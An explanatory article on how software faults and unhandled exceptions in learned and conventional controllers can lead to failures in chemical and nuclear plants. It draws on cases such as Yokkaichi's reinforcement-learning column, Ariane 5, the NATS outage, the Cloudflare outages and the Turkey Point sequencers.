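# Software faults and unhandled exceptions in AI-based control of safety-critical plants

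## What does AI control in industrial plants today, and what stands between it and an accident?

In chemical plants, refineries and power stations, instruments measure temperatures, pressures, flows and levels, and computers adjust valves, pumps and heaters to keep those quantities where the operators want them. For decades the software followed rules that engineers wrote by hand. In the past few years some companies have handed part of the work to learned controllers, such as neural networks, which are trained to map measurements to actions.

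A learned controller is a program that relies on other programs to fetch its measurements, convert their units and pass on its commands, and any of this code can contain ordinary programming mistakes. Some mistakes cause an exception, a signal that a program raises when it cannot complete an operation normally, such as a division by zero. If the programmers wrote no code to handle the exception, the default response is often to stop the program. This may not be safe if the program controls a reactor's cooling valve, because the reactor keeps running. The possible harm depends on how much authority the program had and on what else in the plant acts independently of it.

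### The layers of control

At the bottom are the devices that touch the process: sensors, and the valves and pumps that act on it. Above them sits the regulatory control layer, the conventional feedback loops that hold temperatures, pressures, flows and levels at their target values, or setpoints. Most of these loops use PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative. If e is the deviation of a measurement from its setpoint, the loop computes its output as

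Kp · e + Ki · ∫e dt + Kd · de/dt

The first term responds to the present deviation, the second grows for as long as the deviation lasts, and the third responds to how fast it is changing. Engineers tune the three constants for each loop. The scheme dates from 1922. Yokogawa (2022), a Japanese maker of control systems, says it handles frequent changes of target poorly, as well as several simultaneous outside disturbances, such as weather and varying raw material.

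Supervisory control determines the setpoints. It is usually advanced process control (APC), which uses a mathematical model to predict how the process will respond and sends new setpoints to the PID loops in real time. APC lets a plant run closer to its limits, but according to Yokogawa, it works poorly with rapid vaporisation, large changes in composition and changes to the machinery. The PID loops and supervisory control normally run on a distributed control system (DCS), a network of industrial computers with screens in a control room. Operators monitor the screens, respond to alarms, and move valves by hand where the process is not automated.

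Protecting a plant is a different job from controlling it. An interlock is a simple rule that blocks an action unless certain conditions hold. A safety instrumented system (SIS) is a separate system of sensors, logic and valves that brings the plant to a safe state when a measurement crosses a limit. This automatic shutdown is called a trip. The logic of an SIS is deliberately small, often little more than a comparison with a threshold and a vote among redundant sensors. The international standard IEC 61508 grades safety functions by how rarely they may fail dangerously. If the SIS fails, the remaining defences are mostly passive and mechanical, such as relief valves.

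A safety instrumented system (SIS) is a useful safeguard when a learned controller operates a valve because the SIS is separate from the controller. If both take their temperature reading from one transmitter and the transmitter sticks, the controller acts on a false reading and the SIS never trips. This would be a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly redundant parts fail for the same reason. An SIS also responds only to the quantities its designers chose to measure, so a controller can do considerable damage to product or equipment without crossing any limit.

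### Where AI moves the valves

Yokogawa distinguishes grades of authority for AI in a plant. At the lowest, the AI proposes setpoints and an operator decides whether to use them. At a higher grade, the AI enters setpoints into the existing control loops itself, and at the highest it sets the valve directly. Researchers are testing language models as supervisors of simulated plants, a role that would fall in the lower or middle grades. A distillation column at Yokkaichi in Japan is a well-documented example of AI controlling valves directly.

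The column produces butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber. JSR Corporation owned the column until April 2022, and ENEOS Materials has owned it since. The column has to separate butadiene from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Its liquid level affects the purity of the product, and operators try to heat it with as much waste heat and as little fresh steam as possible. Rain or snow can quickly upset the balance. Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, a case study with interviews from the plant, reports that staff had tried to automate the two valves involved with both the DCS and APC, and had failed. Operators therefore set them by hand, about every 15 minutes according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant* (2026), which Yokogawa sponsored.

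The replacement came from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward for the results, and gradually changes its behaviour to increase the reward. It uses Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), which Yokogawa and the Nara Institute of Science and Technology developed in 2018. A policy is the rule that turns measurements into actions, and dynamic policy programming improves it in small steps by penalising large departures from the previous policy. The kernel part, used instead of a deep neural network, estimates how good an action is in an unfamiliar situation from its similarity to situations already visited. "Factorial" means that the method treats each valve as a separate factor. Ten valves with ten positions each have ten billion joint settings, but only a hundred settings if the program can score each valve separately, so the method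 needs comparatively few trials.

Such training does not prove how the plant will behave under the controller. *A Decade of Learning-Based Control* (Schoellig, Müller and colleagues, 2026), a tutorial on the field, compares what different ways of obtaining a controller can guarantee about the plant and controller together. For model-free reinforcement learning, the family FKDPP belongs to, which learns by trial without a model of the dynamics, it lists the guarantees as "none intrinsic". Any assurance has to come from somewhere else, and at Yokkaichi it came from how the companies introduced the controller and from what they left in place around it.

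Engineers began in August 2020 by building a simulator of the plant from its design information and training the algorithm on it. They then checked the model against past operating data, including its behaviour during past upsets, and against live data, where they asked among other things whether veteran operators were satisfied with its instructions. If they could not explain the model's behaviour, or its energy benefit was unclear, they retrained it. For six months the model only proposed valve settings, which operators typed into the DCS if they agreed. The model then controlled the valves directly, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and there was a planned response to malfunctions of the AI system. "The AI model was never the only safety barrier," Yoshiro Sakura of ENEOS Materials told a Yokogawa conference in 2026.

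From 17 January to 21 February 2022, the model ran the column continuously for 35 days without a manual takeover or any off-specification product. After a maintenance shutdown, the test resumed and continued for most of a year, while outside temperatures varied by about 40 °C. ENEOS Materials formally adopted the system in March 2023, and Yokogawa (2023) reports that it used 40 per cent less steam than manual control. Control Global reports that by 2026 the system had been in routine production for more than four years, through regular shutdowns, with no model-related problems. Yokogawa calls both the test and the adoption world firsts, based on its own survey in 2022 and a market research firm's search in 2023.

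This is a good record, but it comes from the two companies with an interest in it. Two details limit what it can support. The first is that the 2023 announcement cites the same model's continued use after the maintenance shutdown as a sign of robustness, while according to Yokogawa's case study, a new version with higher stability started in April 2022, after that shutdown. If the case study is right, the 840 hours were run by an earlier version than the one used since. The second is that "model-related" covers only the learned policy. The 2022 test also used a plant data interface, a data logger and the DCS, and a fault in the connections between them could stop or corrupt the control too. The published accounts give no figures for such faults.

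The plant staff were relaxed about the risk. "If things go wrong," one of them said in the case study, they could stop the AI and return to normal DCS operation. That is plausible for this column, since a person could run it with an adjustment every quarter of an hour and would have time to notice trouble and step in. Noticing trouble is harder than stopping the AI. During the 35 days, several operators telephoned a colleague to ask whether they might stop the AI, because it was moving the valves in ways they had not thought of. Those moves turned out to be good, but a software fault could also have produced strange valve movements, and an operator watching the screen would have had to tell the two apart.

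### Nuclear plants: documents, and one research reactor

Nuclear plants divide work between AI and people much more strictly. In 2026, operators were offered AI tools for nearly all of the 94 reactors in the United States and accepted them for most, according to an *IEEE Spectrum* article quoted in Slashdot's *How the US Nuclear Plant Fleet Is Leaning Into AI* (2026). The tools search and summarise the plants' many documents and help staff to file reports with the regulator. People oversee the tools, which, in the magazine's words, "don't go anywhere near power plant operations".

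The Nuclear Industry Virtual Assistant comes from the Californian company Atomic Canyon, which had earlier installed a similar product at the Diablo Canyon plant. The Markup's *For the first time artificial intelligence is being used* (2025) reported that the plant's staff were spending about 15,000 hours a year searching records and procedures. The plant's management called the tool a "copilot" and explicitly not a "decision-maker". Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, said there was "no way in hell" he wanted AI running his nuclear plant at that point. A wrong answer from a document tool can mislead an engineer, but the tool cannot move a control rod, and a crash of the program does not affect the reactor.

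A learned program has moved a control rod in one American research reactor, the low-power PUR-1 at Purdue University in Indiana. *The PUR-1 Cyber-Physical Digital Twin* (Theos, Lau and colleagues, 2026) explains that PUR-1 suits such work because it is the first reactor in the country licensed to run on fully digital instrumentation and control, and that most comparable nuclear projects remain conceptual or have stayed away from operating reactors. In July 2026, Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) announced that a team had adjusted the reactor's power from Idaho, through a cloud service in Virginia, by moving an auxiliary control rod. Only part of the control was learned, because the team began with an automatic digital control loop and then added a reinforcement-learning model to make it more autonomous.

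The test aimed only to smooth out small fluctuations around a steady power level, and the reactor's own safety controls had final authority throughout. The announcement does not include the learned part's running time, so the test is hard to compare with the four years at Yokkaichi. The setup put more ordinary software between the model and the machine. Commands sent across three states can arrive late, twice or never, and the receiving code has to respond sensibly in each case.

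More ambitious plans include PROMETHEUS, a project by Idaho National Laboratory and the chipmaker Nvidia to demonstrate an autonomous reactor driven by AI, according to the trade magazine POWER. At an International Atomic Energy Agency symposium in December 2025, a US Department of Energy official suggested that AI could cut the human share in running a plant to 5 per cent. In its 2025 guidance, the agency treats AI as a support for human experts and asks for strict validation and human control, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *L'AIEA envisage d'accroître l'efficacité des centrales avec l'IA*.

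### An invented reactor

Neither Yokkaichi nor PUR-1 has public source code or a public list of faults, so the example here is an invented plant whose numbers are all known. A cooled chemical reactor runs a heat-producing reaction at 150 °C. Once a second, a neural network reads the temperatures and the feed and coolant flows, then sets the cooling valve between 0 and 100 per cent open. A separate SIS, with its own thermometer and its own feed shutoff valve, trips the reactor at 180 °C.

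Without any cooling, the reactor's temperature rises by 0.1 °C per second. The trip point is 30 °C away, so the reactor reaches it after 30 / 0.1 = 300 seconds, during which the network makes 300 decisions. If the valve delivers a share s of the cooling that the reactor needs, and heat removal is proportional to that share, the temperature rises by 0.1 × (1 − s) °C per second and reaches the trip point after 300 / (1 − s) seconds. That is ten minutes with half the necessary cooling and fifty minutes with nine tenths of it.

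The constant rate is an optimistic simplification. Most reactions speed up as they get hotter, so a real reactor would probably cover the last ten degrees faster than the first ten. The controller can also create a hazard by cooling too much, which a high-temperature trip does not detect. The reaction slows and unreacted feed builds up in the vessel. When the reaction picks up again, there is more feed to react, and shutting the feed valve does not stop what is already inside.

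### Fault, error, failure

Engineers who study dependable systems use three everyday words in a narrow sense. A fault is a defect in the system. An error is the wrong internal state that the fault produces when something activates it. A failure is the wrong behaviour that an observer sees from outside. (Control engineers also say "error" for the deviation e in the PID formula, which is a different thing altogether.)

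Suppose the program around the neural network divides the coolant flow by the feed flow to produce a useful input, and nobody wrote a check for a feed flow of zero. The missing check is a fault. In normal operation the feed never stops, so the fault stays latent, meaning it is present but the right input or timing has not yet activated it. Then the feed meter loses its signal for a second and reports zero while the feed keeps flowing. The division now has no ordinary result, and the program is in error. If a later line of code detects this and substitutes the last good reading, the error has no effect outside the program. If the cooling valve goes to the wrong position or stops responding, the controller has failed. For the plant as a whole, that failure is a fault in one component, and the SIS is there to keep it from causing the plant to fail.

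The same division can fail differently depending on the programming language. In some languages it raises an exception, and if no code takes deliberate action, the exception is unhandled and the default response takes over. In others the arithmetic continues with a special value such as infinity or NaN ("not a number", the floating-point value for an undefined result), and the program may go on sending the valve a meaningless command once a second while appearing to work normally. A silent failure like this is harder to detect than a stopped program, because the software keeps running and gives a wrong output without signalling anything.

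The lost meter signal and the missing check are also different kinds of fault. Meters and circuit boards fail through wear, heat and corrosion. Nobody can predict when a particular unit will fail, but manufacturers can measure the failure rate over many units. Redundancy works well against these random hardware failures because two working meters seldom break in the same minute. Software does not wear out. Its failures are systematic, meaning that they come from a design mistake and the same input in the same state causes them again. A spare computer running the same program would receive the same zero and attempt the same division in the same second, so it protects against a burnt-out processor but not against the missing check.

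The right response to a failure depends on the plant. A fail-safe system goes to a safe state, while a fail-operational one keeps working, as an airliner's flight controls must because they cannot safely be switched off in the air. Chemical plants can usually use fail-safe systems. At Yokkaichi the column could also keep producing with the AI switched off, since operators could run it by hand as they had before. The invented reactor has a safe state too, with the feed shut and the cooling running, but a crash of the controller program does not put it there. The feed stays open, the reaction keeps giving off heat, and the position of the cooling valve depends on how somebody wired and configured it, perhaps years earlier.

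## How does an unhandled exception become a system failure?

Suppose the hypothetical reactor's feed meter momentarily reads zero, and the control program raises an exception when it divides by that reading. The meter recovers after a second, so the exception need not affect the reactor. Whether it does depends on a few further steps that the programmer who wrote the division may never have considered.

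### From one line to the whole program

Programmers build software from functions that call one another. Say the reactor's controller has a main loop that runs once a second. The loop calls a function that computes the valve position. That function calls a second one to prepare the network's inputs, and the second calls a third to divide coolant flow by feed flow. While the third function runs, the main loop and the first two functions wait for its result.

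When the division fails, the program raises an exception and stops running the function at that line. It then searches for a handler, which is code written to deal with this kind of exception. The search starts around the failed line and moves outwards through the callers, as far as the main loop. This outward movement is called propagation. Any function without a handler stops where it is, leaving the rest of its work undone.

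A handler next to the division can do something specific, such as reuse the last good ratio. A handler in the main loop may detect only that something in the calculation failed. It can skip this second's update and try again, but the program may already have changed some of its stored values and not others. If the program records the time before the division and the temperature after it, the next pass will divide two seconds of temperature change by one second. A reactor warming at 0.1 °C per second will then appear to be warming at 0.2 °C per second, and the program will raise no error.

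If the search finds no handler, the default response for an ordinary program is usually to print a message and end the process. Many installations have a second program that restarts the first. Restarting clears corrupted memory and works well if the cause has gone, as it has with the feed meter. If the meter were still reporting zero, the controller would start, divide by zero and stop again. Restarting also erases the controller's recent history, so a network that needs the last minute of temperatures must wait a minute or work with gaps.

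Industrial controllers follow the same pattern under different names. In controllers made by Rockwell Automation, an instruction that cannot run causes a "major fault", which stops the control logic unless engineers have written a routine to clear it. Rockwell Automation's *Major Fault State* gives the example of a mistyped recipe number, which can shut down the entire system if the program uses it to look up an address that does not exist. A routine that clears that type of fault prevents the shutdown, but the controller then skips the failed instruction and runs the next one. If the skipped instruction was a call to a subroutine, none of the subroutine runs. The company tells engineers not to write routines that clear every fault, and to log the faults they do clear.

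Some of these controllers run safety logic alongside ordinary control. According to Rockwell Automation's *Fault Routine for Safety Applications*, if the safety program does not clear a fault, the safety task shuts down, and a controller-wide handler can then keep the ordinary tasks running while the safety task remains faulted. This keeps the plant producing, but it is acceptable only if the safety outputs go to their safe state when the safety logic stops, as designers normally arrange.

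### What reaches the valve

When a control program stops, it computes no new valve position, but a separate output module still sends the valve a signal. Rockwell Automation's *Configure User-definable Major Faults* explains that when a major fault stops the logic, the outputs go to the state engineers configured for that case. For one analog module, Rockwell Automation's *Fault/Idle Action Tab 1794-OF8I, 1794-IF4XOF4I/A* lists three responses to a lost connection: reset the output to zero (the default), hold the last value, or apply a value an engineer entered beforehand. Siemens' *Digital output module DQ 8x24VDC/2A 8xM12* (2021) lists equivalent options for switched outputs.

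Many plants fit cooling valves with a spring that opens them when the signal disappears, so a zero signal gives full cooling. In the invented reactor, however, a zero signal closes the valve, and the settings lead to very different results.

| Output after the crash | Cooling | What the temperature does |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | None | Reaches the 180 °C trip point after 5 minutes |
| Last value, from a moment when the valve gave half the cooling needed | Half | Reaches the trip point after 10 minutes |
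| Preset value, valve fully open | Too much | Falls; the reaction slows and unreacted feed builds up |
| Last value, valve closed, until a watchdog acts after 10 seconds | None for 10 seconds | Rises by 1 °C, then depends on what the watchdog does |

Holding the last value after an exception is riskier during an upset than in steady operation, when that value was about right, because the valve is more likely to be in a position where it should not stay. Exceptions are also probably more common during upsets, when unusual readings reach code that has seldom run.

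The last row matters most when the learned controller runs on its own computer and sends commands to the DCS. If the controller crashes, the DCS keeps running and uses the last value it received until something detects that the value is old. A Yokogawa instrument manual describes "mode shedding upon computer failure", in which the control block marks the setpoint as bad and drops to another mode if a remote computer does not renew it within a set time. *EDC Block Modes (RCAS?)*, a discussion among users of Emerson's DeltaV control system, describes the same timeout, which works only if the engineer sets it above zero. ABB, another control system maker, describes a "heartbeat" signal that shows whether an external supervisory controller is running. The heartbeat has to come from the code that computes the commands, because one sent by a separate part of the program can continue after the calculation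 has stopped.

The mode that takes over can be dangerous too. Control's *A complex DCS quandary* describes a fired heater whose temperature reading went off the top of its scale during a busy startup. The control loop should have switched to a "shed mode". It went to manual, held its last output, and supplied enough fuel to keep the temperature rising. Nobody noticed the change of mode, and the loop nearly burnt the heater. No program had crashed, but the fuel valve behaved like one that holds its last value after a crash.

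### Ariane 5: an exception treated as broken hardware

Published investigations trace three software failures outside the process industries from the failed operation to the final outcome. In the earliest, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up on 4 June 1996, 39 seconds after the command to ignite its main engine.

Ariane 5's two inertial reference systems, one active and the other on standby, measured the rocket's attitude and movement with identical hardware and software. According to the Ariane 5 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the failure began in code that aligned the measuring platform before launch. The code had no use after lift-off but kept running for about 40 seconds. On Ariane 4, keeping it running had allowed a quick restart of the countdown after a late hold, which happened once, in 1989. Ariane 5 did not need the feature, but the project kept it so that the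 two rockets would share software.

The alignment code calculated a value called horizontal bias, which depends on horizontal velocity, as a 64-bit floating-point number and then converted it to a 16-bit signed integer. That format can hold only whole numbers from −32,768 to 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal velocity five times as fast as Ariane 4, so the value went out of range and the conversion raised an exception.

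The engineers had analysed every operation that could raise an exception, found seven variables at risk, and protected four of them. They left the other three unprotected, partly to keep the computer's workload below 80 per cent and partly because they judged that the values were physically limited or had a large margin. That judgement was wrong for horizontal bias. The partners had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's specification, and the Board found no evidence that anyone had used trajectory data to check the three variables.

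An out-of-range value in a function the flight did not need could still have been harmless. However, the specification required the same response to any exception, which was to report the failure, store the circumstances in memory, and shut down the processor. The exception was therefore handled deliberately, though not by any code near the conversion. The general response was designed on the assumption that an exception meant broken hardware, in which case switching to a healthy spare is sensible. The standby unit stopped first, at 36.7 seconds. The active unit, with the same software and the same velocity, stopped about 0.05 seconds later.

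The main computer now had no working unit to switch to. The active unit had put a diagnostic bit pattern on the data connection, and the main computer read it as flight data. It calculated a large attitude deviation that had not occurred and swung the engine nozzles to correct it. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees into the airflow and the boosters tore away, which triggered the self-destruct system. The active unit had detected and reported its own failure, but the main computer did not recognize the report. The same thing can happen in a plant if a faulty thermometer sends an error code in the temperature field and the controller does not check for it.

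The Ariane 5 Inquiry Board recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best estimate, though engineers still argue about the general lesson. It also recommended that no software function should run in flight unless the flight needs it. Following that recommendation alone would have saved the rocket.

### UK air traffic control: one flight plan stops the rest

NATS, the company that provides en-route air traffic control in the United Kingdom, uses a program to convert incoming flight plans and extract the part of each route that crosses British airspace. The program had processed more than 15 million plans since 2018, and NATS reports that it had not caused any delays. At 08:32 on 28 August 2023, it received a plan for a flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

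The plan complied with the international rules. According to the Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc's Flight Planning System Failure* (2024), a European system had added extra waypoints to the route, as it normally does. The British software found where the flight would enter UK airspace and then looked for the exit. It rejected two candidates because they were not in the airline's original plan, and then tried DVL. Near the exit, DVL stood for Deauville in France, but the DVL in the original plan was Devil's Lake in North Dakota. The program matched the two by their letters and so placed the flight's exit from UK airspace long before its entry.

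A check detected that this was impossible and raised a critical exception, and the primary system disconnected itself to avoid sending corrupt data to controllers. The secondary system took over, received the same plan, and disconnected itself for the same reason. Both systems were offline about 20 seconds after the plan arrived.

Restarting did not help because the plan was still in the queue. The message switch that supplied the program removed a plan from its queue only after the program had finished processing it, which never happened with this one. Each time engineers reconnected the two systems, the switch sent the same plan again and the program stopped again. The log showed that a problem had occurred and when, but not which flight was involved. Engineers tried a software reboot at 08:59 and full hardware restarts from 11:53. At 12:39 they called the supplier, Frequentis Comsoft,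 whose staff understood the connection between the two systems, and by 12:58 they had a way to move the waiting messages aside. Automatic processing resumed at 14:27.

In the meantime, staff had entered flight plans by hand, at about 60 an hour instead of the usual 800 at busy times. There were no safety incidents, because the system held four hours of earlier plans and NATS limited the number of flights. The disruption affected more than 700,000 passengers and others, and the review estimates the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million.

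NATS had described how to treat duplicate waypoints in a document for the supplier, but the programmers missed it, so the software lacked this logic. In June 2024, further testing showed that the original 2018 software lacked it too, but had a separate check that would have caught the nonsensical route, sent the plan to staff for manual handling and carried on with the others. The supplier lost that check when it rewrote much of the software in 2021. The record of 15 million plans therefore includes plans processed by the earlier version, which would have kept running after the plan from Los Angeles. This makes the record weaker evidence about the version that failed than it appears.

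NATS defended the decision to stop, arguing that the software could not determine whether one plan or many were affected and had no safe way to drop a plan and continue. The supplier added that losing a message could corrupt later updates to the same flight. The review panel still thought the design should have isolated the plan. The 2018 version could do this, which supports the panel's view. Stopping protected controllers from a false route, but it also withheld hundreds of correct plans an hour, because an exception about one flight had propagated to a level where the only available response was to stop everything.

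### Cloudflare: the same file, a crash and a silent failure

Cloudflare passes web traffic between visitors and its customers' sites through programs called proxies. A machine-learning model in the proxies gives each request a bot score, which estimates whether a person or an automated program sent it. The model's inputs, called features, come from a file that Cloudflare regenerates every five minutes and sends to its whole network.

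On 18 November 2025, a change to database permissions caused the query that generates Cloudflare's feature file to return duplicate rows. The proxies had reserved memory for at most 200 features and were using about 60, but the new file had more than 200. Cloudflare was then moving customers from an old proxy to a new one, so the bad file reached two different programs (Cloudflare, 2025).

The new proxy, written in Rust, checked the limit and correctly produced an error value. The code that received the value called `unwrap`, a function that extracts a result if there is one and otherwise stops the running thread. Visitors got error pages. The old proxy gave no errors but assigned every request a bot score of zero. Customers who blocked bots based on the score would have turned away many real people, while customers who did not use it saw no effect.

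The crash was much easier to see, but it still took about three hours to fix. An automated test detected trouble at 11:31. The database cluster was only partly updated, so each new file could be good or bad, and the network alternately recovered and failed. The engineers suspected an attack, especially because Cloudflare's status page, which was hosted elsewhere, happened to go down at the same time. At 13:05 they moved two internal services back to the old proxy, where the effect was smaller, and by 14:30 they had replaced the file with an earlier version. ThousandEyes, a company that monitors internet services from outside, recorded error responses that fitted Cloudflare's account of a crash. A similar measurement of the old proxy would have shown pages loading normally.

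For most of Cloudflare's customers, the crash was worse than the silent failure because it stopped delivery of their pages over a scoring function they could do without. For a reactor that uses the controller's output every second, the silent failure can be worse. Suppose the program cannot read the temperature and substitutes zero, as the old proxy in effect did with the score. The neural network receives 0 °C and closes the cooling valve. The program still reports to its watchdog on time, so the watchdog does not act, and the reactor heats by 30 °C until the SIS trips it. If the program had crashed with the valve closed, a ten-second watchdog would have acted after a rise of 1 °C. Without a watchdog, crashing loses this advantage, because a crashed controller whose valve holds its last value may look much like a working one.

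In a second outage, on 5 December 2025, the old proxy failed instead of the new one. Engineers used an emergency switch to disable a test rule, which they had never done with a rule of that type. The old proxy, written partly in Lua, then looked for a result that the disabled rule had not produced, and raised an exception. The fault had been in the code for years. Cloudflare (2025) says the outage lasted 25 minutes and affected customers who account for about 28 per cent of its web traffic. It also says the error did not occur in the new proxy, because Rust's type system prevents this sort of mistake. Rust had not prevented the November crash, when the programmer had explicitly told the program to stop.

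In its 2026 account of the repairs, Cloudflare attributed both outages to code that assumed its inputs would always be valid. It now forbids calls to `unwrap` outside tests and build scripts, and its systems keep using the previous file if they cannot read a new one.

### What carries over to a plant

A true velocity, a valid flight plan and a file from the company's own database set off these failures, rather than attacks or garbage data. A plant has similar inputs, such as a feed rate above the old maximum after an upgrade, or two instruments with the same name. A learned controller may be more exposed to such inputs than a PID loop, which usually needs one measurement and one setpoint. A neural network may need dozens of inputs in a fixed order. An engineer who adds a sensor can change that list without touching the controller, much as the database change altered Cloudflare's file.

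An exception in nonessential code can also stop an essential function that runs in the same program, as happened with Ariane's alignment code and Cloudflare's bot scores. In a plant, the nonessential code might be a data logger or an energy calculation. If it shares a process with the code that commands the valve, an exception in it can stop the valve commands. Engineers can reduce that risk by running it in a separate process.

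NATS had four hours of stored flight plans, and its engineers and their supplier needed almost four and a half hours to isolate the bad one. The invented reactor can go only five minutes without cooling before it trips, so nobody will diagnose an unfamiliar fault in time, and only responses that engineers chose beforehand can help. A plant is better protected than the rocket, which had no safe state and whose only spare ran the same software. The plant's separate SIS would still trip the reactor after any of these failures if the temperature rose too high.

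Cloudflare's remedy of keeping the last good file is also of limited use for a valve, because a valve position is correct only while process conditions stay the same, whereas a list of features stays correct for hours or days. Web requests are largely independent of one another, so most new requests went through normally once the engineers had restored the file. A reactor, however, retains the effects of an outage as heat or unreacted feed. If the cooling valve closes and the controller resumes after 200 seconds, it takes over a reactor at 170 °C, a temperature at which it may have had very little training.

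## What does the record of software faults in real plants show?

Unlike failures of rockets and air traffic control systems, which happen in public, a software fault in a plant can go unnoticed for years. The most detailed public accounts come from American nuclear power stations, whose operators must report to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) any condition that could have kept a safety system from working, even if no accident followed. The software events below are therefore mostly nuclear. Most are also old, and all involve conventional software, but a learned controller depends on the same kind of code for its inputs and outputs.

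### Turkey Point

Turkey Point in Florida has two reactors, Units 3 and 4. If a reactor starts to lose its cooling water, or the station loses its outside electricity supply, devices called load sequencers start the emergency pumps and fans in a fixed order, so that the emergency generators do not have to pick up everything at once. Each reactor has two sequencers, and each controls its own set of equipment. In late 1991 the owner, Florida Power & Light, put new sequencers into service that used programmable logic controllers, industrial computers widely used to automate factories and plants. NRC's *Design Defect in Safeguards Bus Sequencer Test Logic* (1995) is the company's own account of how the new sequencers failed.

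The new sequencers could test themselves. When a selector switch was set to AUTO, a sequencer simulated fifteen emergencies, about one an hour, then sat idle for an hour and started again. During a test, the program blocked its own outputs so that the simulated emergency would not start real pumps. If a real signal arrived, the program was supposed to abandon the test and unblock the outputs.

On 3 November 1994, Unit 3 was at full power and Unit 4 was down for refuelling. Engineers testing Unit 4's safety systems triggered a safety injection signal, the command to pump borated water into a reactor that is losing coolant. Each unit's high-pressure injection pumps also back up the other unit, so sequencer 3A should have started its pump three seconds later. The sequencer received the signal, as a light on its cabinet showed, and left its self-test as intended, but it never sent the start command,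 so the pump did not start.

The fault was in the logic that held the block. In simplified form, the program blocked the outputs if

a test signal was present, or (the outputs were already blocked and a real signal was present).

The part in brackets is a latch, which keeps a state in place once something has set it. When a real emergency signal arrived in the middle of an affected test, the test signal cleared correctly. But the outputs were already blocked, and the real signal kept the block on, which prevented the pumps from starting.

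The sequencer could fail to respond to a real signal during five of the fifteen tests, if the signal came at least 15 seconds after the test began. For about five hours in every sixteen, a sequencer on AUTO would therefore not have responded to a signal from its own reactor (four hours) or from the neighbouring reactor (one hour). The defect had no effect in accidents that included a loss of outside power.

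All four sequencers had the same logic, so the spare equipment gave less protection than it seemed to. After a large pipe break, at least one of the reactor's two low-pressure pumps has to start, and each depends on one of that reactor's own sequencers. If the two test cycles ran independently, both sequencers would have been blocked for one signal in sixteen (1/4 × 1/4), and if they ran in step, for one in four. The second rate exceeds the limit for even the least demanding grade in IEC 61508, which allows a protective function to fail on at most one demand in ten.

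The fault had appeared before. Between their installation and November 1994, the sequencers received real signals four times. On three of these occasions, including the loss of outside power during Hurricane Andrew, the switch was not on AUTO and the sequencers worked. On the fourth, a spurious signal at Unit 3 earlier in 1994, one injection pump did not start. Engineers blamed an intermittent failure because they could not reproduce the problem. Once they knew about the latch, they could reproduce it on a simulator. It had looked random because it depended on how far the sequencer had got in its test cycle.

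The designer of the logic and an independent verifier had both missed the interaction. The test programme had tried real signals during only some of the self-tests. Goldberg (1995), president of the company's nuclear division, wrote in *Reply to Notice of Violation* that the company had adopted a new and complex technology without adequate expertise to review it, and that the extent of the testing had produced "a false confidence". The company's analysis lists four kinds of accident signal that the defect could affect, and the cycle has sixteen steps, so only 64 tests would have covered every pairing of signal and step on AUTO. Thirteen of them would have failed, as long as the tester waited 15 seconds into each step.

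### The 60-millisecond and half-second faults

Florida Power & Light turned off the self-test, which left the sequencers fully able to do their job. The plant could do without the faulty function, as Ariane 5 could do without its alignment code. The company also hired consultants to review the design, and in January 1995 they found a fault unrelated to the self-test.

After a loss of coolant, spray pumps cool the building around the reactor if the pressure inside it gets very high. The sequencer's time slot for starting the pumps ended about 13 seconds after the accident signal, and the start command lasted only until the slot ended. If the high-pressure signal arrived in a window of about 60 milliseconds near the end of the slot, the command could be too short to close the pump's circuit breaker. The company assumed that the signal was equally likely to arrive at any moment in a two-minute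 period, which makes the chance of it arriving in that window 0.06 / 120, or one in 2,000.

Testing would have been a poor way to find this fault. A tester choosing moments at random would need about 1,400 attempts for an even chance of hitting the window once, and the company doubted that even sophisticated timing equipment could produce the failure repeatedly. The consultants found the fault by studying the logic, and they criticised the original verification plan because it "relied almost completely on testing".

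In June 1995, engineers checking the corrections for these two faults found a third. If the safety injection signal arrived between 15.5 and 16 seconds after a loss of outside power, the sequencer sent open and close commands at the same time to the breakers that feed the 480-volt equipment. When this happens, a protective circuit in each breaker ignores the close command until both commands clear and a new close command arrives. The sequencer did not send a new one. In the worst case, the equipment on all four sequencers would have stayed without power, including the cooling fans for Unit 4's diesel generators, and the generators would have overheated after roughly 14 minutes. The breaker circuit worked as designed, so a test of the breaker alone would not have revealed the fault.

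The company judged the risk from each of the three faults to be minor. It estimated that the latch had raised the yearly probability of core damage by about 2 in a million, or 3.2 per cent of the plant's total. That estimate depends heavily on operators starting the pumps by hand. Two days after the discovery, six crews responded to simulated accidents with failed sequencers. In the large pipe break with outside power available, the slowest crew took 3 minutes 15 seconds. The company had calculated that the fuel would stay within its temperature limit if injection began within four minutes, so the margin was only 45 seconds. In training sessions that summer, before anyone knew of the defect, crews had needed four to five minutes to line up all the equipment after a complete sequencer failure, although they would have started some of the pumps sooner.

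### An alarm program that stopped without crashing

On 14 August 2003 a blackout cut power to 50 million people in eight American states and Canada. A power grid is outside the process industries, but its operators rely on alarm software much as plant operators do. According to the U.S.-Canada Power System Outage Task Force's *August 14th Blackout*, the alarms in the control room of FirstEnergy, an Ohio utility, stopped at 14:14 without anyone there realising.

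The cause was a race condition, a fault whose effect depends on the relative timing of code running at the same time. Two processes could write to the same data if they coincided within a window of milliseconds, and this corrupted the data and sent the alarm program into an endless loop. According to The Register's *Tracking the Blackout bug* (2004), engineers at GE Energy, the software's maker, took about eight weeks to find the cause and could reproduce the fault only by adding delays to the code. GE said the software had run for more than three million hours without the fault appearing.

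The stalled alarm program stayed on the server while unprocessed events accumulated, and at 14:41 the server failed. The system then moved its programs to a standby server, as designed, but it moved the alarm program in its stalled state, and the standby failed 13 minutes later. A hot standby normally copies a program's state so that it can take over without a gap, but here it copied the error as well.

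Technicians restarted the first server at 15:08. The start-up checks confirmed that every expected process was running, including the alarm process, but it was still not producing alarms. The technicians did not ask the operators whether the alarms had come back. In the control room, paper charts kept scrolling with a flat line at the last valid reading, and the Task Force found no sign that anyone had noticed.

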